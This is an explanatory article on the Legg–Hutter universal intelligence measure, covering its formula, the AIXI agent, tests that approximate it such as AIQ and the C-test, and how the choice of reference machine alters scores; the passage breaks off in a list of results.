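# The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure and its problems

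## How the measure is built

The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure is a formula that assigns a number to any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot, a dog or a person. The number is the agent's average success across all the tasks a computer could in principle generate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the full version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They called the quantity universal intelligence, while others call it the Legg–Hutter score. Its symbol is Υ (capital upsilon). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to give some formal grounding to the terms artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

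Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that applied to machines as well as people. An IQ score cannot do this, because it only places a person relative to some human group. Machines may differ by many orders of magnitude, and a ranking among them would keep shifting as their population changed. Legg told Fievet in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (2005) that human intelligence is one specific case of a more global concept.

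### From expert definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from psychology. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Their 2007 paper builds mainly on ten. Some are very short, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Others, such as David Wechsler's, add purposeful action and rational thought.

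Legg and Hutter found three features common to these definitions. The definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual who interacts with something outside. They refer to success, profit or adjustment, all of which require a goal. They also stress learning, which implies that the individual does not know the surroundings in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combined these features in an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ..." The first published wording, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), differed only in having "general ability" instead of "ability".

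Legg and Hutter's informal definition mentions no particular skill. A well-known statement signed by 52 experts defines intelligence through abilities that include reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat such abilities as causes of intelligence, so an agent could in principle succeed equally well by means that no human has.

Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for their similar outlook and dealt separately with others that fit less well. One of these was Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which they thought only replaced the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that some researchers would object to their own definition, and claimed only that it was fairly mainstream.

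### Actions, observations and rewards

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter use the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent is any rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Anything can produce the rule, including a person pressing buttons.

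The reward is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much of it as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that an agent understands instructions. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. The dog always wants treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick. Similarly, the environment defines the agent's task by determining when the agent receives reward.

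Legg and Hutter give the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better, and an agent that keeps count of the results can learn this and switch.

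### Value, and the cap on total reward

The value of an agent in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

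Reinforcement learning usually handles this by discounting, which multiplies a reward i rounds ahead by γ^i, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with that discount has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single measure of intelligence, and each choice of γ would give a different one. Another option they considered was to use weights of 1/i², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, roughly as people seem to do.

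Legg and Hutter eventually dropped discounting and instead required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. The sum of rewards is then always finite, and V lies between 0 and 1. The Two Coins Game as described breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would satisfy the rule if the reward in round k were 2^−k, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. An agent that always guesses 1 would then have a value of 1/2, and one that guesses at random would have a value of 1/3.

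Each environment now sets its own trade-off between early and late reward. The shrinking coin game offers half of its money in the first round, while another environment might give no reward for a million rounds. An obvious objection is that the real world has no such cap. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not something the world itself provides. Strictly, then, the framework should have a third part, a goal system that does the interpreting, and the cap would apply to that part. They include the goal system in the environment to keep the framework simple.

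### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, but they include only those whose probabilities a program can compute. The full class that probability theory allows is uncountably large, some of its members have no finite description, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Environments that involve chance still qualify, because a very short program can compute that a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads, even though no program can predict the tosses. Given enough time, a computer could also simulate any law of standard physics in this sense, by computing the probabilities it gives.

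Infinitely many environments remain, and equal positive weights on all of them would add up to infinity, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, when an IQ test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but a candidate who wrote 58 would lose the mark. They conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for doing so, which it does if simpler environments get more weight.

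The qualifier "on average" matters because a more intelligent agent can do worse in some environments. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks the player "yes or no?" about each one. Every yes wins the note. By the 13th note a sensible player says yes automatically, and the man shoots them, as he had always planned to do to anyone who said yes at that point. A player who failed to notice the pattern might have survived. The sum includes environments like this, but on any ordinary computer the game with the gun takes a longer program than the game without it, so it gets less weight and the sensible player scores higher overall.

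Simplicity now needs a number. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, a fixed universal computer on which program length is measured. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long string of random bits has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. For an environment, K(μ) is the complexity of its position in a fixed list of all computable environments. K measures how complicated the environment is, not how hard it is to do well there. A very complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still gets a low weight.

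The weight is 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves it. If the reference machine's program were chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular ten-bit program would come up with probability 1/1,024, which is the weight of an environment whose shortest program is ten bits long. No valid program on this machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

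Occam's razor alone does not determine this exact rule. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) noted, in the parallel case of weighting strings of data, that any function that falls as K rises would respect the principle. The halving comes from the coin-toss picture, and weights that fell more slowly would give complex environments more influence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

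### The formula

With these parts in place, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ that pays at most 1 in total. V(π, μ) corresponds to the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, the sum to the "wide range of environments", and 2^−K(μ) to Occam's razor. The score always lies between 0 and 1, and no agent reaches either end. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out, the class includes one environment that pays full reward whatever happens and another that never pays anything. K is not computable, and so neither is Υ.

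A made-up example with only three environments shows how the arithmetic works. The shortest programs that describe them are 2, 3 and 6 bits long. A simple generalist does well in the first two environments and fails in the third, while a specialist has mastered the third but fails in the other two.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Generalist: value | Generalist: weight × value | Specialist: value | Specialist: weight × value |
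|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 bits | about 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.016 |
| Score | | | | 0.325 | | about 0.016 |

The specialist's perfect record earns about a twentieth of the score that the generalist's imperfect one does. The specialist would need perfect results in 21 different six-bit environments to overtake the generalist. Six bits is also very short for a program. If the shortest program for some game had 1,000 bits, perfect play at that game would add less than 10^−300 to an agent's score.

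### How some example agents compare

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a few agents. They argue for the ranking step by step, based on which patterns each agent can exploit, without running the agents or giving numerical scores.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail, because it exploits no regularities, even simple ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter do not prove which of the two scores higher.

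Both fall below a crude learner that Legg and Hutter call "basic". For each observation, it keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action. It takes the action with the highest average nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This lets it learn some structure in many environments, both simple and complex.

Basic has no memory of its last action, and a very simple environment exposes this. The environment pays 2^−k in round k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. An agent can solve it by alternating between two actions, but to discover this it has to relate each action to the one before. A second learner, "2back", keeps its statistics on the last two rounds and finds the pattern.

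Memory does not help an agent in an environment modelled on a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in round k receives a reward of 2^−(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. Both basic and 2back consider only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. A third learner, 2forward, climbs because it maximises the sum of the next two expected rewards.

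The order runs from basic through 2back to 2forward, which matches intuition, but the argument for it has gaps. 2back can represent every pattern that basic can, but it has a much larger table to fill and gathers experience for each entry more slowly. In an environment that gives most of its reward early, basic might well score higher. Legg and Hutter claim only that the more flexible agent does better "in general", and they say that more complex agents are usually hard to order at all. They do not place humans on the scale. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher.

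### AIXI, the agent at the top

AIXI, the agent that scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure, predates the measure. Hutter proposed it in 2000. It is a theoretical agent that no machine could fully implement, and it assumes nothing about its environment in advance except that it is computable. As Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and discards those that contradict the history so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. It then calculates the weighted average reward each plan would earn across these programs, allowing for every way the environment might respond, and takes the first step of the best plan. It repeats this process after each observation.

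Hutter also used this expected reward to compare agents. In his 2003 article, one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward, by AIXI's weights, is at least as high at every point of every possible history. Two agents are unranked if each has the higher expected reward in some histories. The Legg–Hutter score is based on this relation but uses only the comparison at the start, before any history, so any two agents can be compared.

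A lottery helps explain why AIXI comes first on that line. Suppose the lottery picks one environment, each with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent acts in it without being told which one it is. The lottery is itself an environment, a blend of all the others. An agent's expected reward in the blend is its value in each environment times that environment's probability, summed over all environments, which is Υ. In the toy case, the lottery picks A with probability 1/4, B with 1/8 and C with 1/64, and in the remaining 39/64 of cases the agent gets no reward. The generalist's expected reward is 0.325, the same as its score. Leike and Hutter build this identity into their definition of the score and prove the linearity behind it, for a version with discounted rewards and a slightly larger class of environments.

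AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward in the blend. It follows almost directly that no agent can have a higher Υ, provided that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. AIXI therefore has the highest expected reward possible for an agent that starts with only the weights. This makes it the most intelligent agent only if Υ measures intelligence, and AIXI's top score is no evidence that it does. Hutter came close to saying so in 2003, when he wrote that a proof that his order relation was reliable, as he believed it was, would prove AIXI universally optimal.

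The top score also does not guarantee success in every environment. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 1 leads to full reward forever and action 0 to none, and in the other the effects are reversed, so no agent can do well in both. If the first environment has a weight of 1/4 and the second 1/8 (again invented figures), the agent with the highest score takes action 1 and never gets any reward in the second. Genewein and colleagues similarly concede that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI wins only as the set grows broader.

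In 2007 Legg and Hutter made a stronger claim, that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. Hutter's earlier account of such results concerns a family of agents, each with a blend fitted to one restricted class of environments. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class AIXI faces, which is all computable environments. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any two agents that differ in some choice, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice over the second's. They write that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

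The underlying problem is that AIXI may explore too little. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can forever avoid an action that it wrongly expects to be bad. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI with an unlucky choice of weights never comes to act optimally in its environment, and adding deliberate exploration can help. An agent that explores this way may eventually do well in environments where AIXI stays stuck, but it cannot have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI.

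## Why the score cannot be computed, and the tests that approximate it

No program can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, because no program can calculate K. Legg and Hutter called this the main drawback of their definition. The tests based on their idea all replace K with something else, so each measures something slightly different from Υ.

### Why no program can calculate K

For the proof, suppose that a 10,000-bit program can take any string and return its K. We can then build a second program around it that goes through all strings, shortest first, calculates K for each, and prints the first string whose K is above one million. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.

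The second program contains the first one, a search loop and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the first program takes 10,000 bits and the loop takes 1,000, the whole program has about 11,020. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. A longer first program leads to the same contradiction, because the threshold can always be raised, and raising it from a million to a billion adds only about ten bits.

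We cannot find K by running every program in order of length until one prints the string, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them all (the halting problem). Every term of Υ contains a K, so the same problem affects the whole score. Symmetry can still settle the score of a few special agents, such as one that acts at random, but not of the rest.

Υ would be hard to calculate even if someone supplied every value of K. The infinite number of environments matters least, since a finite number of them carry almost all the weight. Endless interaction is a bigger problem, because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward but don't limit how late an environment may give it, so no fixed number of rounds guarantees that the remaining rewards are negligible. With a discount of γ = 0.95, a tester could stop after 100 rounds, because all later rewards together would be at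 most 0.6% of the maximum. A tester who generates environments by writing random programs will also get some that never finish computing their reply to an action and others that exceed the cap, and no general check detects either fault.

### Approaching the score in the limit

K can still be approached from above. A computer can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one so far that has printed the string. The record can only fall, and it eventually reaches K. But the search never shows whether the record has reached K, or how far above K it still is, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

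Legg and Hutter defend the measure by arguing that a definition does not have to be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. In mathematics, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, meaning that no program can compress it much. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for many, and a sequence that passes may still have a deeper pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the definition and look for better tests.

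This is a good defence of the concept, but in their introduction Legg and Hutter also ask for a definition that is ideally "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". Anyone who says that one real machine has a higher Υ than another is relying on a test, or on an argument like the one Legg and Hutter used to rank basic, 2back and 2forward.

### A table that almost matches AIXI

AIXI is not computable, so no program can equal its score. Leike and Hutter proved that programs can still come arbitrarily close to that score, or to any other score an agent attains.

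The proof uses a look-up table. With γ = 0.95, the first 90 rounds account for 99% of the total discounted reward. The table lists every sequence of observations and rewards that could occur in those rounds, together with the action AIXI would take next. After round 90, the agent repeats one fixed action forever. Its score cannot differ from AIXI's by more than 0.01, and a longer table would narrow the gap further. The table is finite, so a program can contain it, but it would need more than 10^27 entries even if the environment could send only two different signals in each round. The theorem also gives no way to fill in the table, since that would require working out AIXI's choices.

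The proof relies on discounting, which the 2007 measure does not use, but a similar argument works for the top score. A finite number of environments have almost all the weight, and in each of them AIXI earns almost all of its expected reward within a finite number of rounds. A long enough table therefore scores close to AIXI under this measure too, though there is no formula for how long it must be.

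Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that some undiscovered result limited the scores of computable agents. They added that if humans scored above the limit for feasible machines, something in humans would have to be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out a limit below AIXI's score for programs in general, but it doesn't establish how high a program small enough to build can score.

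### AIQ: sampling random programs

Legg and Veness built the most direct approximation of Υ, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They avoid K by generating programs at random, one coin toss per bit, so the sampling itself favours short programs and does the work of the weights. The estimate is then a plain average over N sampled programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · (reward in program 1 + reward in program 2 + … + reward in program N)

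The resulting weights are not quite the same as those in Υ, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and open and close loops. Legg and Veness chose BF because random BF programs are easy to generate. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance.

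In each cycle, the agent's actions go onto the program's input tape and the program runs. The first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, so they don't need to know whether it would ever stop. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. They also drop the cap on total reward, because they cannot tell whether a program will exceed it, and instead add up undiscounted rewards over fixed-length episodes.

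The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. For example, the BF program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it out twice, as the reward and as the observation. If the actions are numbered 0 to 4, an agent that always picks 4 receives +100 in every cycle, or −100 with the sign reversed. Legg and Veness run every program both ways, so any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, whether it acts at random or follows an elaborate strategy.

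Legg and Veness tested five learning agents. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Q(λ) extends Q(0), and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment from recent history and plans by simulating possible futures. They searched for the best settings for each agent and used 10,000 samples per test, except for MC-AIXI, which requires far more computation.

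In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from lowest to highest: Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes, all of them scored lower because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI no longer came first, though the other four kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's complex model of the world is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short episodes, but failed. Which agent counts as the most intelligent therefore depends partly on episode length, which has no counterpart in Υ.

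Legg and Veness's test ranked the agents in the expected order, but they think no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. An experiment can only show that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated, and that no insurmountable difficulty arises. Their result does rule out some possible failures, such as scores too noisy to separate the agents, but it is weak evidence for Υ in particular. Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case and HLQ(λ) refines Q(λ), so almost any reasonable set of learning tasks might have put these agents in the same order.

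The sampled environments were also very small. In a set of 200,000 valid programs, almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting as environments, and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible. For the tests, they sampled more heavily from the programs that contribute most to the uncertainty of the result, which cut the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer to 20%. This made the estimates more precise without changing what they estimate, so short programs had the same influence on the score as before.

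*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated Legg and Veness's experiments. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Legg and Veness had reported that changing the number of possible actions and observations made no qualitative difference. Vadinský agreed about observations but found that the number of actions had some effect. He judged AIQ reliable overall but warned that the differences between agents were small, perhaps because the environments were not complex enough.

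A later experiment, reported in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It compared Q-learning, which dates from 1989, with two methods of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to act. Scores differed greatly after short training, but with enough training all the agents reached similar maximum scores. The more likely explanation is that small BF programs give the newer methods little chance to show an advantage, since deep reinforcement learning is useful mainly in much richer environments. But the newer methods may also have no advantage in general ability.

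### The C-test: puzzles graded by complexity

Another way round the problem is to replace K with a measure of complexity that a program can calculate. Leonid Levin's Kt, from 1973, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(number of steps p takes) : U(p) = x }

A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a Kt value of 30 bits (20 + log₂ 1,024). Once a search has found it, no program that is longer than 30 bits or runs for more than 2^30 steps can have a lower value, so the search can end. Legg and Hutter suggested Kt as a possible basis for a test of their measure. They thought it reasonable to count time, since few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

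José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already used Kt in 1998 in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. One easy item, with a complexity of 9, is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one, with a complexity of 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between the alphabet backwards (a, z, y, x) and every second letter forwards (a, c, e, g).

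Each puzzle must also have only one defensible answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a sequence that fails this requirement. Two rules fit it, and neither is clearly simpler. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write one a and then two of every other letter, the next letter is d.

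Legg and Hutter reported that the C-test had given intuitively reasonable results with people, and in 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. Their main criticism was that the test isn't interactive, so the person or program taking it never has to explore or give up a reward now for a larger one later. Grading the puzzles also took a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs, whereas AIQ can run whatever programs it draws. As a result, AIQ's users know the length of one program that produces each sampled environment, but not the environment's complexity.

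### The anytime test, and people against Q-learning

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an interactive test meant to work for any biological or artificial system, at any level of ability and any speed. It is also meant to give an approximate score whenever the tester stops it, with longer tests giving more accurate scores. To make this possible, the test adapts the complexity of the environments to the agent instead of always drawing them from the same distribution.

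Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test, without its adaptive part, to 20 people and to Q-learning. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. The player moves between three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, and the player has to work out which is which. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random play averages 0. Each test had seven exercises and 350 steps in total, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. The researchers had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on random environments.

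The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse when the pattern of moves was more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They acknowledged that most of their simplifications, including the tuning, favoured Q-learning, and that the exercises may have been too few and too short. But longer exercises might have helped Q-learning more, because it needs many steps to learn. They mainly blamed the distribution of environments, the part of the test closest to Υ. They argued that a universal prior, which gives most of its weight to very simple patterns, leaves no room for rich interaction, such as building on earlier knowledge or dealing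 with other agents.

Legg and Veness suspected instead that the result arose because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the test departed too far from Υ to count against it, because the language that generated the test's environments could not express every computable environment.

Another possibility is that the result was roughly right. Legg and Hutter had thought that some learning algorithms might score higher than people. An experiment with 20 people and such short exercises cannot settle this, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that people and Q-learning were equal. Researchers judged both this test and AIQ by their prior opinions of the agents, which left the tests little chance to change those opinions. Legg and Veness counted it in AIQ's favour that it produced the expected order,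 and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted this test when people failed to beat Q-learning.

### A C-test for language models

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a successor to the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. The "programs" are descriptions in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The test measures each description in bits, based on the probability the model assigns to it given the start of the sequence, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits. It then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes, as in Kt.

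The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small model. Gemini 3.6 Flash invented the sequences and looked for rival rules that fitted the same terms but continued differently. Qwen3-14B certified a sequence by continuing it correctly with the help of a hint, and the smallest hint that worked set the difficulty. Because the models taking the test got no hint, a weak model can certify puzzles that much stronger ones cannot solve. Of 151 sequences, 107 gave consistent results, 71 of those had no serious rival rule, and Qwen3-14B certified 51.

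Twelve language models took the test, and each had to give the next five terms correctly. Success correlated with difficulty at −0.79. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and their ability on the new test correlated with the index at 0.76. The strongest of the twelve, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate below one third on puzzles above about 190 bits. The hardest certified puzzle measured 380 bits.

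These are encouraging results for a small test, but the difficulty figures are upper bounds, because the search may have missed hints that would lower them. Running time, which makes Kt computable, also added almost nothing to the prediction, since the size of the hint alone had a correlation of −0.78. Legg and Hutter's objection to the first C-test still applies, because the new one also consists only of sequences. Hernández-Orallo suggests interactive tasks as a possible next step.

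The results also depended on the reference model. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, certified only 32 puzzles and gave many of them a higher difficulty than Qwen3-14B did.

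## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

The weights in the Legg–Hutter score depend on which computer runs the programs, and Legg and Hutter did not specify one. Giving every environment the same weight would avoid the choice, but it can make the measure useless.

### Why equal weights fail

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Edmonds argued in 2006 that this makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, which their measure does not do.

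Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, modelled environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. If all such environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the agent has two actions. There are four ways to assign rewards to the actions: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight, each action earns 1/2 on average. In the next round the environment is in a new state, and the agent can't infer the rewards there from earlier ones, so the average is again 1/2 and an agent that learns scores the same as one that tries to fail.

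Hibbard thought the ban on repeated states was realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that the physical universe never returns to an earlier state. He concluded that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps an agent predict their future. Weighting by program length does this, but program length depends on the reference machine.

### The invariance theorem

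Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translation program. If a translator of c bits lets machine U′ run programs written for U, and one of d bits does the reverse, then for every object x:

K on U′ ≤ K on U + c, and K on U ≤ K on U′ + d

This is the invariance theorem. The numbers c and d depend on the two machines but not on x. If an object has a complexity of a million bits, a difference of a thousand bits hardly matters. But the Legg–Hutter score gets most of its weight from environments with very short programs, where a difference of a thousand bits would outweigh everything else.

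Changing the reference machine can divide an environment's weight by up to 2^c or multiply it by up to 2^d, where c and d are the lengths in bits of the programs that translate between the two machines. So an agent is certain to stay ahead of a rival only if its original score was more than 2^(c+d) times the rival's. With two ten-bit translators, that factor is about a million, and a translator for a real programming language is much longer than ten bits.

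The earlier example with three environments shows how easily a ranking can flip. The generalist scored 0.325 and the specialist about 0.016. Suppose a new machine runs environment C when given the one-bit program "1", and runs any old program when given that program with a 0 in front.

| Environment | Old length | New length | New weight | Generalist: weight × value | Specialist: weight × value |
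|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 6 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | | 0.1625 | 0.5 |

The specialist now leads by about three to one, although neither agent has changed. No program became more than one bit longer or more than five bits shorter, so c is 1 and d is 5. The generalist's lead was about 21 to 1, and only a lead of more than 64 to 1 would have been certain to survive the change of machine.

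### A machine for any environment

Hibbard took this to its limit in a result published in 2009. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a machine on which every agent's score satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

The proof starts with any universal machine and an n for which 2^−n is less than ε, and builds a new machine from them. On the new machine, the program "1" runs μ. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. All other programs run forever and produce nothing.

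The environment μ now has a weight of 1/2. The old weights added up to at most 1, and the extra zeros divide them by 2^(n+1), so all the other environments together add less than ε to a score. Eleven zeros are enough for an ε of 0.001. The new machine is still universal because it can run every program the old one could.

If μ is chess against a fixed opponent that Deep Blue nearly always beats, Deep Blue scores close to 1/2 on this machine, and hardly any agent can score more. On an ordinary reference machine, though, Deep Blue ranks below the crude learner "basic".

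The same construction gives AIXI a low score if AIXI uses the weights of a different machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. Let μ be an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the first action is anything other than a, 0 if it is a, and no reward after that. μ is computable even though AIXI is not, because μ's program only has to contain one action. On Hibbard's machine for μ, AIXI scores less than ε, while an agent that always takes some other action scores at least 1/2. One action is enough for this argument, though Hibbard's own version uses a table of everything AIXI might do in the first n rounds.

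### Priors that an agent never unlearns

In that example AIXI failed a test designed against it. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can also make AIXI behave badly permanently. Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which they can construct for any computable policy, including one that does nothing.

Suppose AIXI gives 1% of its weight to the usual blend of all environments and 99% to a copy of that blend in which the reward is always 0 once the agent departs from the chosen policy. On a scale where 1 is the most it could earn from now on, AIXI expects at most 0.01 from departing, because only the original blend can still give any reward. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

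Experience does not correct this. As long as the agent follows the policy, the blend and its copy give identical predictions, so no observation can change the 99 to 1 odds. AIXI would have to depart from the policy to learn that the threat is empty, and it calculates that the risk is too high.

A program that only predicts does not have this problem, because it receives the same next symbol regardless of its guess. If the sequence is computable and involves no chance, the number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to this bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine therefore matters only for short sequences, and that putting existing knowledge in front of a short sequence largely removes the effect there too.

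Leike and Hutter give the example of a game that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per round, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. A dogmatic prior can still hold AIXI to the worse policy by making it expect to lose later rewards if it deviates. If AIXI looked only one round ahead, it would guess well, because those later rewards would not affect its choice.

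Three results about the score follow, each for any ε, however small:

- For any fixed version of the score, there is an AIXI with a different prior that scores within ε of the minimum.
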